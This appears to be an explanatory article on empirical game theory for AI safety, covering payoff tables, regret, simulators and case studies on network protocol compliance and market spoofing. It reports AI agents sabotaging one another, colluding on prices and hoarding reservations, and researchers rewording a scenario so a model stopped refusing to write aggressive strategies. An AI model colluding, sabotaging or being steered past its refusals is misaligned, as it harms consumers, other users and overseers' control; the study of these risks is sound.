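# Empirical game theory and multi-agent methods for analysing the safety of AI systems

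## Games, equilibria and models built from simulation

Empirical game-theoretic analysis is a method for studying situations where several decision-makers affect one another's results. An analyst simulates their interactions, estimates how well each one does under each combination of behaviours, and then applies game theory to the estimates. Computer scientists developed the method around 2000 for auctions and markets. It is relevant to AI safety because AI agents, meaning systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, increasingly share codebases and markets with other agents, and some of the harm they can do there arises only from their interactions.

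Most safety testing examines one model at a time. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) criticises published benchmarks for this, and Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026) criticises system cards, the reports on testing that developers publish with a new model. Apart from some basic capability tests in the card for Anthropic's Opus 5, Anderson found only one multi-agent evaluation in system cards, a test called Vending Bench Arena. Good results for single agents do not show how a group will behave. According to *Beyond Component Testing* (2026), agents that are acceptable individually can together produce problems such as conflict, deadlock, duplicated work and delay.

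In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) gave two copies of the language model GPT-3.5 extra training on local driving rules. One copy learned the American convention of pulling right for an emergency vehicle, and the other learned an Indian convention of pulling left. Pairs without the extra training failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations, while the specialised pairs failed in 31 of 40. Either rule works if everyone on the road follows it, so testing each model against its own rules would not have revealed the problem. Because the experimenters chose training data that made the conventions clash, the failure rate does not indicate how often such clashes will happen in practice.

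### Three kinds of failure

Hammond and colleagues sort multi-agent failures by what the agents want and by whether anyone wants them to cooperate. The driving models are a case of *miscoordination*, in which agents with the same goal fail to make their actions compatible. In *conflict*, agents with partly different goals reach one outcome when another would have been better for at least one of them and no worse for the rest. Their everyday example is an AI assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later and cancel the others. One such assistant is a nuisance, but if many people in a city used one, diners would be unable to book tables and restaurants would be left empty.

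*Collusion* is cooperation that other people have good reason not to want. German petrol stations began to adopt adaptive pricing algorithms widely in 2017. Assad and colleagues (2020), as summarised by Hammond and colleagues, found that adoption raised margins by 28% in markets with two competitors. This increase is strong but indirect evidence of collusion. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gives examples among Claude agents of miscoordination (conflicting code changes that the agents abandoned), conflict (sabotage between agents with incompatible instructions) and collusion (price-fixing).

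The line between miscoordination and conflict is not always clear. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) treats agents that exhaust a shared reserve as miscoordinating. Hammond and colleagues classify the depletion of a common resource as conflict, because each user gains by taking more. To decide which description fits a given case, one has to write down what each agent would gain from each outcome, and game theory has a standard way of doing that.

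### The parts of a game

A game has *players*, each with a set of *strategies*, which are complete rules for how to act. A strategy can be a single action, such as "swerve", or a whole trained model. A *strategy profile* is one choice of strategy for every player, and a player's *payoff* is a number that measures how well the resulting outcome serves that player's goal. Harm to anyone else, such as a motorist who pays more for fuel, does not enter a player's payoff unless that player cares about it, so the analyst has to track it separately.

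*Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2024), the standard survey of the method, illustrates the notation with two people choosing between a Bach and a Stravinsky concert. Both would rather go together than apart, but each prefers a different concert. Each cell of the payoff table gives the row player's payoff first.

| | Column picks Bach | Column picks Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
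| **Row picks Bach** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Row picks Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

A *best response* is a strategy that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the others play. If Column picks Bach, Row's best response is Bach, which gives Row 3 instead of 0. A *Nash equilibrium* is a profile in which every player is playing a best response, so nobody can gain by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. Both profiles in which the two players attend the same concert are Nash equilibria.

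*Regret* measures how far a profile is from equilibrium. Write $\sigma$ for the profile, $\sigma_{-i}$ for the part of it that everyone except player $i$ plays, $S_i$ for the set of strategies open to player $i$, $t$ for any one strategy in that set, and $u_i$ for player $i$'s payoff. Player $i$'s regret is

$$\epsilon_i(\sigma) = \max_{t \in S_i} u_i(t, \sigma_{-i}) - u_i(\sigma),$$

the best payoff available by switching alone, minus the payoff the player gets now. The regret of the whole profile is the largest of these figures, $\epsilon(\sigma) = \max_i \epsilon_i(\sigma)$. Suppose Row goes to Bach and Column to Stravinsky. Both get 0. Row could get 2 by switching to Stravinsky, and Column could get 2 by switching to Bach, so the regret is 2. At a Nash equilibrium it is zero, and analysts call a profile with regret of at most $\epsilon$ an $\epsilon$-Nash equilibrium.

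Players may also randomise, in which case $u_i$ stands for the average payoff. The concert game has a third equilibrium, in which Row picks Bach three times in five and Column picks it two times in five. Neither can do better by changing only their own odds. They miss each other 52% of the time and average 1.2 each, less than either would get by going together to the concert the other prefers. A profile can therefore have zero regret, and so be stable, while giving both players poor payoffs.

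### Five standard games

Much of the literature on cooperation uses a handful of two-player, two-action games. In three of them, the actions are conventionally called "cooperate" and "defect", and the payoffs are $R$ (reward) when both cooperate, $P$ (punishment) when both defect, $T$ (temptation) for defecting against a cooperator, and $S$ (sucker) for cooperating against a defector. The ranking of these four payoffs determines which game is being played. The last column of the table lists the safety situations that Cobben and colleagues match to each game.

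| Game | Order of payoffs | Equilibria without randomising | Safety situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | $T > R > P > S$ | both defect | capability races |
| Stag Hunt | $R > T > P > S$ | both cooperate; both defect | adopting safe practices |
| Chicken | $T > R > S > P$ | one cooperates, the other defects | brinkmanship |
| Coordination | any match beats any mismatch; no quarrel over which match | either match | setting standards |
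| Battle of the Sexes | any match beats any mismatch; each player prefers a different match | either match | setting standards |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player does better by defecting whatever the other player does. Defecting against a cooperator yields $T$, which exceeds the $R$ from mutual cooperation, and mutual defection yields $P$, which exceeds the $S$ from cooperating with a defector. If both players defect for this reason, each gets $P$ when both could have had $R$. With $T=5$, $R=3$, $P=1$ and $S=0$, mutual cooperation has a regret of 2, the amount a player could gain by switching alone, and mutual defection has a regret of zero. Cobben and colleagues give the example of two rival states deciding whether to accept verifiable limits on autonomous weapons. Each would most like to build while the other holds back, but both are worse off if both build than if neither does.

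In a Stag Hunt, players may fail to cooperate because each fears the other will defect. A textbook chapter, *Practical Reasoning in Potentially Cooperative Decisions*, compares the game to group work that succeeds only if everyone contributes. Nobody gains by defecting on a partner who cooperates, but cooperating alone is the worst outcome. Suppose the payoffs are 4 for mutual cooperation, 3 for defecting on a cooperator, 2 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating alone. A player who thinks the partner will cooperate with probability $p$ expects $4p$ from cooperating and $3p + 2(1-p)$ from defecting, so cooperating is better only if $p$ is above two-thirds. Two agents that both want mutual cooperation can therefore miss it because neither is confident enough that the other will cooperate.

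Chicken is named after the contest in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. *Social Dilemmas*, another textbook chapter, gives the example of parents providing refreshments for a school party. A busy parent would most like someone else to bring them, then to share the job, then to do all of it, and would least like the party not to happen. If each parent holds out for the other to give way, there may be no party. Unlike the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken rewards a player who can convince the other that they won't yield, but if both players do this at once, they crash.

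In a Coordination game, no player has a reason to hold out, and the only danger is that the players settle on different conventions, as the two driving models did. The concert problem above is a Battle of the Sexes game. Both sides prefer either agreement to none, but each agreement favours a different side, and they can fail to agree if each presses for its own.

All of these games except pure Coordination can be *social dilemmas*, in which the players' own incentives or fears lead to an outcome worse for all of them than another they could have reached. Cooperation is not always desirable, however, because it can harm people outside the game. For example, two petrol stations choosing between a high price and a price cut can easily face the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma. Cooperating then means acting as a cartel, so motorists are better off when the stations defect.

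Analysts have to work out which game a real situation matches. Cobben and colleagues used the language model GPT-5.1 to sort 1,612 entries from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a public catalogue of AI risks. The model classed 604 as strategic and matched each of those to an average of three standard games. A one-line description of a risk seems to leave the payoffs largely unspecified, and the payoffs determine which game it is.

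### A simulator in place of the payoff table

Anyone can fill in the payoff table for two drivers choosing between two actions, but nobody can do so for trading programs that bid in a series of auctions, or language models that work together for hours. In these settings, a strategy is a long conditional rule, chance affects every run, and the payoff depends on everything that happens during the run. Game theorists have traditionally simplified such situations until the mathematics became manageable, and then had to argue that the parts they dropped did not matter.

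Empirical game-theoretic analysis is an iterative method that uses simulation instead of a formula, so the analyst does not have to leave out a situation's complications. It requires only a simulator, a program that takes one strategy for each player, plays the situation out and reports each player's payoff. In an example from Wellman and colleagues, three bidders compete for three goods sold one after another, and the winner of each auction pays its own bid. Each bidder offers a fixed fraction (0.3, 0.5 or 0.7) of the value the next good would add to what it has already won.

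1. **Simulate.** The bidders are interchangeable, so the 27 possible profiles reduce to ten distinct ones. Wellman and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations of these.
2. **Estimate.** The average payoff over the runs of a profile becomes that profile's entry in the table. When all three bid 0.3, each earns about 51.5. One who switches to 0.5 gets 44.2, and one who switches to 0.7 gets 28.9.
3. **Solve.** Since neither switch pays, everyone bidding 0.3 is a Nash equilibrium of the estimated table, and the only one without randomising.
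4. **Extend.** The analyst adds a strategy and checks whether the solution survives. A bidder who tries 0.4 against two rivals at 0.3 earns 50.48, so the equilibrium holds. A fraction below 0.3 would be the natural thing to try next, as shared restraint has paid the bidders well so far.

The claim that there is only one equilibrium depends on a payoff difference of 0.1. When all three bidders bid 0.5, each earns 36.8, but a bidder who drops to 0.3 earns 36.9. Only this difference rules out the profile as a second equilibrium, and a small sampling error could reverse it.

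The table of estimates is the *empirical game*. It differs from the *underlying game*, the real situation that the analyst cares about, in three ways. The simulator is only a model of that situation, the players can use only the strategies that someone has included (which makes it a *restricted game*), and the payoffs are averages from a finite number of runs. An equilibrium of the empirical game may not be an equilibrium of the underlying game for any of these reasons, and much of the research on the method tries to determine when this happens.

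### Why look for stability at all

Agent-based modelling also begins with a simulator. Its practitioners, who came mostly from the social sciences, give each agent a rule, run the population and study the result. Early advocates tended to reject strict rationality and equilibrium in favour of evolution and adaptation. Wellman and colleagues think the approach is too flexible on its own, because some set of rules will produce almost any outcome. A modeller can make a simulated market crash, but the crash means little unless we know why agents would keep following the rules that caused it. Searching for equilibria limits the analysis to behaviour that the players would have no reason to abandon.

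Behavioural tests, which record what particular models do in a particular setting, are the more common tool in AI safety. In one of Anthropic's tests, pricing agents matched one another's prices to the penny even after the experimenters had removed every direct channel between them. An empirical game of the same market would add an estimate of what a seller earns by undercutting the rest. If undercutting is profitable, some firm will sooner or later replace its agent with one that does it, and the high prices may not last. Otherwise, there is less reason to expect competition to lower prices.

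Real agents often do not play equilibria. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) reports that in 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had two colleagues play the game a hundred times in a row, and the colleagues did not settle into constant defection. John Nash commented that a hundred rounds make a different game from one, and that people cannot reason backwards through so many moves. Language models may depart from equilibrium for different reasons. The better argument for using equilibria is probably that developers and users choose which agents to run and tend to keep the ones that get results, so an equilibrium is a weak forecast where nobody is selecting in this way.

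In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by switching strategy while the others keep theirs. But when both players run on the same model, whatever leads one to switch may well lead the other to switch too. Hammond and colleagues note that some decision theorists think an agent facing a near-copy in a Prisoner's Dilemma should cooperate for this reason. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2024), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, propose a research programme on the game theory of advanced AI agents because such agents differ from the players the theory traditionally assumes. Most empirical game analysis still uses the ordinary definition of equilibrium.

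### From trading agents to trained agents

Wellman and colleagues trace the idea of a game with a deliberately limited set of strategies to Armantier and co-authors in 2000. The earliest published example they have found of a game with payoffs estimated from simulated strategies is in William Walsh's 2001 doctoral dissertation, on auctions that decide which firms form a supply chain. Walsh then joined a group at IBM that was modelling automated pricing. Their joint 2002 paper was the first to argue explicitly for finding the equilibria of simulated games, and it covered pricing and bidding games with up to twenty agents and three strategies. It also introduced a compact table that lists how many agents play each strategy, but not which ones. For twenty interchangeable agents and three strategies, this reduces the number of strategy profiles from about 3.5 billion to 231.

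At the University of Michigan, Wellman and a succession of doctoral students turned this into a general method, which had its present name by 2006. Much of their material came from the Trading Agent Competition, a series of simulated markets open to research teams. Teams wrote their trading programs separately, so nobody knew beforehand how the programs would affect one another. The 2003 supply-chain tournament had bouts of ruinous price cutting, which Wellman's group later explained with an empirical game. Jordan, Kiekintveld and Wellman point out in *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of the TAC Supply Chain Game* (2007) that a tournament tests only some of the possible combinations of entrants. A program that wins one tournament may therefore do badly against different opponents.

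A second line of work grew out of evolutionary game theory, which treats strategies as competing for shares of a population. Researchers at Maastricht University used it to study poker and auctions, and Karl Tuyls and colleagues later applied it at DeepMind to programs that had learned to play Go and StarCraft. In 2017, DeepMind researchers combined both lines of work with deep reinforcement learning, which trains neural networks by trial and reward. Their procedure, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), trains a new strategy against the current solution of the empirical game and adds it to the table, so the analyst no longer has to write every strategy by hand. Language models have since made it even easier to create players, because a paragraph of instructions is enough to define one.

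## Turning a safety question into a game that can be simulated

Suppose a company lets two coding agents work in the same repository and wants to know whether they will interfere with each other's work. To turn this question into a game that can be simulated, an analyst first has to decide who the players are, what strategies they have, what the simulator contains, what the payoff is and how to record harm. Any of these decisions can change the answer.

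Later sections develop the following invented example. Two agents work on shared code in a session of ten merges, where a merge adds an agent's changes to the code. Each agent either Waits for the other's work or Forces its own change through. An agent's payoff is its average score per merge, from 0 to 10, on the tasks its user gave it.

| | Agent B Waits | Agent B Forces |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent A Waits** | 6, 6 | 2, 8 |
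| **Agent A Forces** | 8, 2 | 3, 3 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, with $T=8$, $R=6$, $P=3$ and $S=2$. Forcing gives an agent a higher payoff whatever the other agent does (8 instead of 6, or 3 instead of 2), so Force/Force is the only Nash equilibrium. The two payoffs add up to 12 if both Wait, 10 if one Forces and 6 if both Force. If the agents took turns Forcing, each would average 5, which is less than the 6 each gets if both Wait.

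### Who the players are

The players should be whoever can change strategy in response to the payoffs. In the repository, that could be the agents, the users who write their instructions, or the company that supplies the underlying model. If an agent follows its prompt exactly, the user chooses the strategy. Anyone the analyst leaves out becomes part of the simulator and follows a fixed rule. This is reasonable for a participant who never adapts, but it can make a defence look better than it is if a real attacker would respond to it.

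Choosing the players is harder when many people rely on the same few models. *Who Is Really Playing?* (Shaki, Hartman and colleagues, 2026) treats the models as the players and calls them guidance providers. Their clients follow their instructions. Each provider tries to maximise the total payoff of its own clients, and no client knows which provider is advising the other side.

The first example is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player −2, mutual defection gives each −4, and a player who defects on a cooperator gets 0 while the cooperator gets −5. If the clients were the players, they would all defect and get −4. Suppose instead that one provider advises 90% of the clients in each role and a second provider advises the other 10%. The large provider's clients mostly meet each other. If it tells them all to cooperate, they average $0.9 \times (-2) + 0.1 \times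 (-5) = -2.3$, which is better than the −4 they would get by defecting. The small provider's clients also mostly meet cooperators, so it tells them to defect, and they average $0.9 \times 0 + 0.1 \times (-4) = -0.4$. This pair of recommendations is the only equilibrium. Both sides cooperate in 81% of encounters, whereas an analyst who treated the clients as the players would predict no cooperation.

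The change of players matters only if some provider can advise more than one role in the same encounter. Shaki and colleagues prove that when each provider serves a single role, the equilibria are the same as in the original game. In the repository, a provider that advised both agents and cared about their combined score would compare totals of 12, 10 and 6 and tell both to Wait.

A provider with a large share of the clients is at a disadvantage in this Prisoner's Dilemma, but not in every game. In a three-role game that rewards whoever is in the majority, the larger provider always does better. In a ten-role game that rewards groups of exactly four, a provider advising four roles averages 12.25 per client and one advising five averages 9.998, because the fifth client cannot join the winning group. We therefore can't assume that concentration among AI suppliers generally helps or hurts cooperation.

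When the game repeats, providers that care enough about the future can sustain almost any outcome that gives each of them more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it. Providers see what clients did but not who advised them, so it is hard to tell which provider deviated. The proof solves this by reviewing one provider at a time. The provider under review makes occasional test moves at random, secret times. If the total departure from the agreed behaviour is ever larger than that provider could have caused alone, someone else must have deviated too, and the review moves on to the next provider. If departures are too frequent but never that large, the others punish the provider under review.

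These theorems assume a possible future in which clients obey and providers optimise results across all their clients. Shaki and colleagues say that developers now typically optimise models to give each user a useful answer. For a repository today, the agents or their users are probably still the better choice of players, but the analyst should at least check whether both agents run on the same model.

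### What counts as a strategy

The simplest option is to count each action as a strategy, as the table above does with always Waiting or always Forcing. This keeps the game small, but it leaves out conditional rules such as "Wait until the other agent Forces". Those rules often make cooperation possible, so a game without them may make cooperation look less likely than it really is.

A second option is to count each prompt as a strategy, so that one model with a "cooperative" instruction and the same model with a "selfish" one fill two rows of the table. This suits questions about what users might ask for, but the label on a row may not describe the model's behaviour. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) reports that Claude stayed prosocial even under a selfish prompt in a public goods game, in which players decide how much to put into a shared pot. A row labelled "selfish"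 would then have recorded the payoffs of fairly generous play.

An analyst can also have models write strategies as programs and enter those programs in the game. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for strategies for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, 25 for each of three attitudes (aggressive, cooperative and neutral), and had ChatGPT-4o turn them into code. They preferred this to asking for one move at a time because earlier work had found that models choosing single moves miss simple patterns, such as an opponent who copies them, and because users can inspect and test a program before they deploy it. However, a deployed model that chooses one move at a time may not behave like the program it would have written.

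Researchers may also have to change a scenario to get a model to write the programs. When one scenario involved academic researchers hiding findings from a colleague, Claude 3.5 Sonnet frequently refused to write an aggressive strategy. Willis and colleagues changed the setting to commercial engineering, and the refusals stopped. Dropping the refused strategies would have left the game without some of the behaviour they were trying to study.

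Labels are also a problem when the strategies are programs, because one label can cover very different behaviour. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, repeated the design with four newer models. Against one another, the "aggressive" programs from Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated in 41% of moves, while those from GPT-5.4 Mini did so in fewer than 1%. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) also groups strategies into types and fills each cell of the payoff table with one type's average against another. Such averages describe what a kind of prompt typically produces, but they can hide a single program that does far better than the rest of its group, the one a user under competitive pressure would keep.

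Finally, a whole model can be a strategy. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) describes a tournament in which each model is given the history of play and chooses to cooperate or defect every turn. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) describes tournaments between models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and classic hand-written strategies. Treating a whole model as a strategy is natural if companies are choosing between suppliers. But this kind of strategy is also the most opaque, since nobody can read the model's rule in advance, and it is unclear whether a language model behaves consistently enough to have a stable payoff.

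A good test of a game's strategies is whether someone really chooses between them. If the repository's users can edit prompts but cannot change the model, an equilibrium between models does little to predict what those users will do.

### What goes into the simulator

The simulator has to specify everything the strategies leave open, including what each agent can see, who moves first and when the interaction ends. The ending matters a great deal in a dilemma, because an agent that knows the tenth merge is the last has no future cooperation to protect and may as well Force. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, some matches last exactly 50 rounds and others have a 5% chance of ending after each round. The second kind lasts 20 rounds on average, but players never know in advance which round will be the last. If real coding sessions have no fixed end, telling agents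 there will be ten merges could lead them to Force when they otherwise would not.

With language models, the wording of the task is also part of the simulator. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* gives the example of a prompt that calls defecting "a great strategy", which would probably bias the results. Researchers can vary the wording to find out how much it matters. The experiments in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) combine six descriptions of the context with four games and two treatments, for a total of 48 prompts.

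### Payoff and harm

The payoff should measure whatever leads a player to keep or drop a strategy. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, each agent is instructed to earn the highest total score and told that nothing else counts, so the payoff is clear. A deployed coding agent is more likely to be told to finish a feature. If its user judges it by finished features but the analyst scores it on lines of code, the analyst will find the equilibrium of a different game from the one the agent is playing.

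Payoffs should leave out any harm that doesn't affect the agents' own rewards. Suppose the analyst dislikes overwritten work and takes 3 points off for Forcing. Forcing now earns 5 against an agent that Waits and 0 against one that Forces, so Waiting is always better and the model predicts that both agents will Wait. But agents in the real repository don't lose those 3 points, so the analyst has assumed the conclusion.

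Harm therefore needs its own measure, taken from the same runs. For the repository, it could be the number of merges, out of ten, that leave the shared code failing its tests, since those failures harm the people who use the software. The sum of the payoffs can't replace this measure because it shows only how well the two agents do together, and they can do well by harming others, as with the petrol stations.

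### What each step leaves out

These choices lead from the underlying game to a simulator, then to a restricted game and finally to an empirical game, and something can be lost at each step.

| Step | What can get lost | Example from the repository |
|---|---|---|
| Underlying game to simulator | features of the setting that nobody programmed | a human reviewer who rejects forced changes |
| Simulator to restricted game | strategies that nobody included | Waiting until the other agent Forces, then Forcing back |
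| Restricted game to empirical game | exact payoffs, and sometimes separate players | an estimate of 6 for a payoff that is really 5.8 |

Losing strategies has an effect that runs in one direction. Let $X_i$ be the strategies the analyst has included for player $i$, and $S_i$ all those the simulator would accept. For any profile $\sigma$ made up of included strategies,

$$\max_{t \in X_i} u_i(t, \sigma_{-i}) - u_i(\sigma) \;\le\; \max_{t \in S_i} u_i(t, \sigma_{-i}) - u_i(\sigma).$$

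The left side is the player's regret in the restricted game and the right side is the regret with every strategy available. Adding strategies can raise regret but never lower it. Always-Wait against always-Wait has a regret of 2 in the table, and it will have a regret of at least 2 however many strategies the analyst adds. Force/Force has a regret of 0 so far, and a new strategy could overturn it. With exact payoffs, then, a finding that a profile is unstable is final as far as the simulator goes, while a finding that it is stable is provisional. (The agents might still end up Waiting under some pair of conditional rules, but that would be a different profile.)

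The damage from a mistake at the first step has no comparable limit. If the real repository has a reviewer and the simulator doesn't, running the simulator more often will only give a more precise answer about a repository without a reviewer.

The last step can reduce the number of players as well as precision. A game with thousands of participants has too many strategy profiles to simulate, so analysts often let one player represent many. Two studies that predate language-model agents did this in different ways.

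### Would computers follow a security protocol?

*Analyzing Incentives for Protocol Compliance in Complex Domains* (Wellman, Kim and Duong, 2013) studies introduction-based routing, a protocol meant to deter attacks on a network. A computer can make a new connection only through an introduction by others that already have connections. Each computer keeps its own reputation scores and passes on reports of misbehaviour. Earlier simulations had shown that such networks resist attack well if every honest computer complies. It remained unclear whether each would choose to comply, because compliance sometimes means turning down a useful connection.

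A strategy was a set of policy settings, such as the minimum reputation a stranger needs. The researchers classed one region of these settings as compliant and the rest as non-compliant. The largest of their three simulated networks had 4,956 computers: 4,851 clients, 49 servers, 49 internet providers and 7 central introducers. They reduced these to six players. Three players each represented 1,617 clients, and the other three represented the servers, the internet providers and the introducers. Attackers followed fixed rules and were not players. The network detected 90% of attacks, and 30% of the undetected attacks succeeded.

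In that network, attackers targeted only servers, and servers complied in all 11 equilibria with regret of 10 or less, which is tiny next to payoffs above 100,000. Compliance was mixed among clients and internet providers. In a second network, where clients were also targets, both clients and servers complied in all 13 equilibria. The third network had a single equilibrium, in which the servers did not comply, but their policy was close to the borderline and a compliant one would have earned only 22 less. The researchers concluded that computers exposed to attack have good reason to comply, that intermediaries have little reason to, and that the resulting compliance is enough to meet the protocol's security aims.

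The first conclusion is better supported than the last. The results list the compliance rate at each equilibrium, but not how many attacks succeed, which is the harm the protocol is meant to prevent. Across the 11 equilibria of the largest network, between 1% and 99% of computers complied. The rate also depends heavily on how it is calculated. In the third network, it was 97% when every computer counted equally and 25% when each of the four roles did.

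Another doubt about the reduction is that one player stands for all 49 servers, so they can only comply or defect together, as if they shared a guidance provider. A single server might do better by ignoring the protocol while the other 48 keep the network safe, but this game cannot represent that option. The second network had two server players, which helps a little, but each still chose for half the servers.

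### Manipulating a simulated market

Wang, Hoang and colleagues (2021) avoided this problem in *Spoofing the Limit Order Book*. Spoofing means placing large orders that one intends to cancel, so that others misread supply or demand. It works on traders who learn from the order book, the list of offers waiting for a match. Wang and colleagues gave ordinary traders 11 strategies, four that learned from the order book and seven that ignored it. A trader's payoff was its gain from trading, including the value of what it held at the end. Wang and colleagues measured harm separately, by how far spoofing moved prices, how closely prices tracked the asset's underlying value, and the total gains of all ordinary traders.

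They used nine environments, which varied in how sharply the asset's value moved and how well traders could observe it. They simulated each one with 28 and with 65 traders, with and without a spoofer, for a total of 36 settings. They reduced the smaller markets to four-player games, but by a different method. To work out what a player earned from a strategy, they had one trader use it and split the other 27 evenly among the other three players' strategies, so that a trader could deviate alone.

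Without a spoofer, some traders learned from the order book in 16 of the 18 settings. These traders generally made prices more accurate and raised total gains, but a spoofer could fool them. The researchers then added a spoofer that kept a false order for 200 units just below the best genuine bid. They held the traders' strategies fixed and compared 20,000 pairs of runs per setting, identical except for the spoofing. Spoofing raised prices in every setting where some traders learned from the order book. In the 28-trader markets, these learners together lost an average of 184, while the other traders together gained 19. The net loss of 165 is about 1% of the 18,389 that traders could have gained in total.

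Keeping traders' strategies fixed isolates the immediate damage from spoofing. To see what would happen once traders adapted, Wang and colleagues solved the games again with the spoofer present. Fewer traders learned from the order book, but in most settings some still did, so the market could still be manipulated. Total gains were generally lower than without spoofing, although the effect was unclear in the larger markets where traders observed the asset's value poorly.

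The spoofer's profit would have been a poor measure of the harm. In a separate test, a manipulator that bought one unit, spoofed for a while and then sold made 206.1 on average in the smaller markets, compared with 201.8 for the same trades without spoofing. The extra 4.3 is much smaller than the 165 that ordinary traders lost, though the two figures are not strictly comparable because the spoofing in this test was much briefer.

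The spoofer in these games was part of the simulator and followed one rule. It could also cancel its orders instantly, so unlike real manipulators, it could count on never having to honour one. In later simulations, *The Effect of Liquidity* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found spoofing much less profitable, and less harmful to other traders, in markets where trading partners are easy to find. An analyst who had simulated only such markets might have concluded that spoofing was a minor problem.

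## Estimating payoffs from simulation runs

Once the simulator and the strategies are fixed, the analyst fills in the payoff table, most simply by averaging many runs of every profile, as in the auction example. This is called direct estimation. Write $u_i(s; y_j)$ for player $i$'s payoff in run $j$ of profile $s$, where $y_j$ stands for everything that chance decided in that run. The estimate from $m$ runs is

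$$\hat{u}_i(s) = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} u_i(s; y_j).$$

In the repository, payoffs vary between runs because the users' tasks are drawn at random and the models' outputs are partly random. Two agents that both Wait might score 7.1 and 5.2 in one run and 4.8 and 6.3 in the next, even if each averages 6 over many runs. Halving the typical error in an average takes about four times as many runs. The total cost is the number of profiles, times the runs for each profile, times the cost of a run.

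### How many profiles there are

With $n$ players and $k$ strategies each, there are $k^n$ profiles. If the players are interchangeable, only the number using each strategy matters. Draw a dot for each player and a bar between one strategy and the next. Every arrangement of $n$ dots and $k-1$ bars is then a distinct profile, so there are

$$\binom{n+k-1}{n}$$

of them. For 20 agents with 5 strategies, this comes to 10,626, compared with about 95 trillion without symmetry.

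The number of profiles still grows quickly. Wiedenbeck and Wellman (2012), in *Scaling Simulation-Based Game Analysis through Deviation-Preserving Reduction*, calculate that a game with 15 agents and 15 strategies has over 77 million profiles, which would take more than two years to simulate at one second each. They also describe how this growth limited earlier research on trading. In the IBM group's 20-agent game, a fourth strategy would have added 1,540 profiles to the original 231.

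### Simulating only part of the table

Checking whether a profile is an equilibrium requires only part of the payoff table, because regret depends only on that profile and the ones that a single player can reach by switching strategy. To test whether everyone using strategy A is an equilibrium of the 20-agent game, the analyst needs payoffs for just five profiles, the one where all 20 agents use A and the four where one agent has switched to another strategy. If every agent instead randomises between A and B, the analyst needs payoffs for 81 profiles. These are the 21 ways to divide 20 agents between A and B, plus the 60 profiles in which one agent plays one of the other three strategies while the remaining 19 divide between A and B.

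An analyst who checks only that a safe outcome is a stable equilibrium could miss a harmful equilibrium that is just as stable.

If there is no obvious candidate, the analyst can use *minimum-regret-first search*, which Patrick Jordan and co-authors proposed in 2008. For each profile simulated so far, the analyst records the largest gain found from any one player switching strategy. The profile's true regret is at least this large. The analyst then takes the profile with the smallest recorded gain, simulates one of its untested deviations and updates the record.

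In the repository, the search might begin with both agents Waiting. Simulation shows that an agent gains 2 by switching to Forcing, so the analyst moves to the profile where one agent Forces and the other Waits. The Waiting agent can then gain 1 by Forcing, which leads to Force/Force, where neither agent gains by switching. In a game this small, the search simulates every profile, but Wellman and colleagues report that in larger games it typically confirms a low-regret profile after covering a small fraction of the table.

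The search treats each estimate as exact, so an unlucky average can lead it away from a real equilibrium. It also looks only for equilibria in which no player randomises, and some games have none. No search can greatly reduce the number of simulated profiles in every game, because finding an exact equilibrium of a two-player game can require all of them. Fearnley and co-authors showed this, and Wellman and colleagues summarise their results. If each player has $k$ strategies, simulating $2k-1$ profiles is always enough to find a profile whose regret is at most half the range of payoffs. With 100 strategies each, that is 199 of the 10,000 profiles. The guarantee is weak, however. Half the range in the repository is 5 points, and no profile in its table has a regret above 2.

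### Predicting payoffs without simulating them

Another option is to fit a model to the profiles already simulated and use it to predict the rest. Wellman and colleagues try a very simple version on their three-bidder auction. To predict what a bidder would earn at 0.4 against two rivals at 0.3, they average the payoffs for 0.3 and 0.5 and get 47.85, compared with 50.48 from simulation.

The size of this error may matter less than its form. An average of two payoffs can never exceed the larger one, so this method could not have shown that 0.4 beats both of its neighbours, a result that would overturn the equilibrium at 0.3. The method also requires strategies that lie on a scale, and two prompts, for example, have no obvious midpoint.

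More flexible models avoid the first problem. Sokota, Ho and Wiedenbeck (2019), in *Learning Deviation Payoffs in Simulation-Based Games*, train neural networks to predict what each strategy would earn against a given mix of strategies in a population. The networks learn from a tiny fraction of the game's possible outcomes. But a fitted model can be wrong where it has little data, and if it overestimates payoffs there, an equilibrium search may lead to that region. A sensible precaution is to use the model to find candidate equilibria, then simulate each candidate and its deviations directly.

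### Letting a few players stand for many

The network security study in the previous section used hierarchical reduction, in which each player controls a block of agents. The spoofing study used *deviation-preserving reduction*, which Wiedenbeck and Wellman introduced so that one agent could deviate alone. If $N$ agents are reduced to $n$ players, each player controls one agent and treats each other player as controlling $(N-1)/(n-1)$ agents.

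In their example, 25 agents are reduced to five players. When the analyst estimates one player's payoff, that player represents one agent and each of the other four represents six. If two players choose A, one chooses B and two choose C, the analyst has to simulate three profiles of the full game, one for each strategy's payoff.

| Payoff needed | Agents using A | Agents using B | Agents using C |
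|---|---|---|---|
| for a player who chose A | 7 | 6 | 12 |
| for the player who chose B | 12 | 1 | 12 |
| for a player who chose C | 12 | 6 | 7 |
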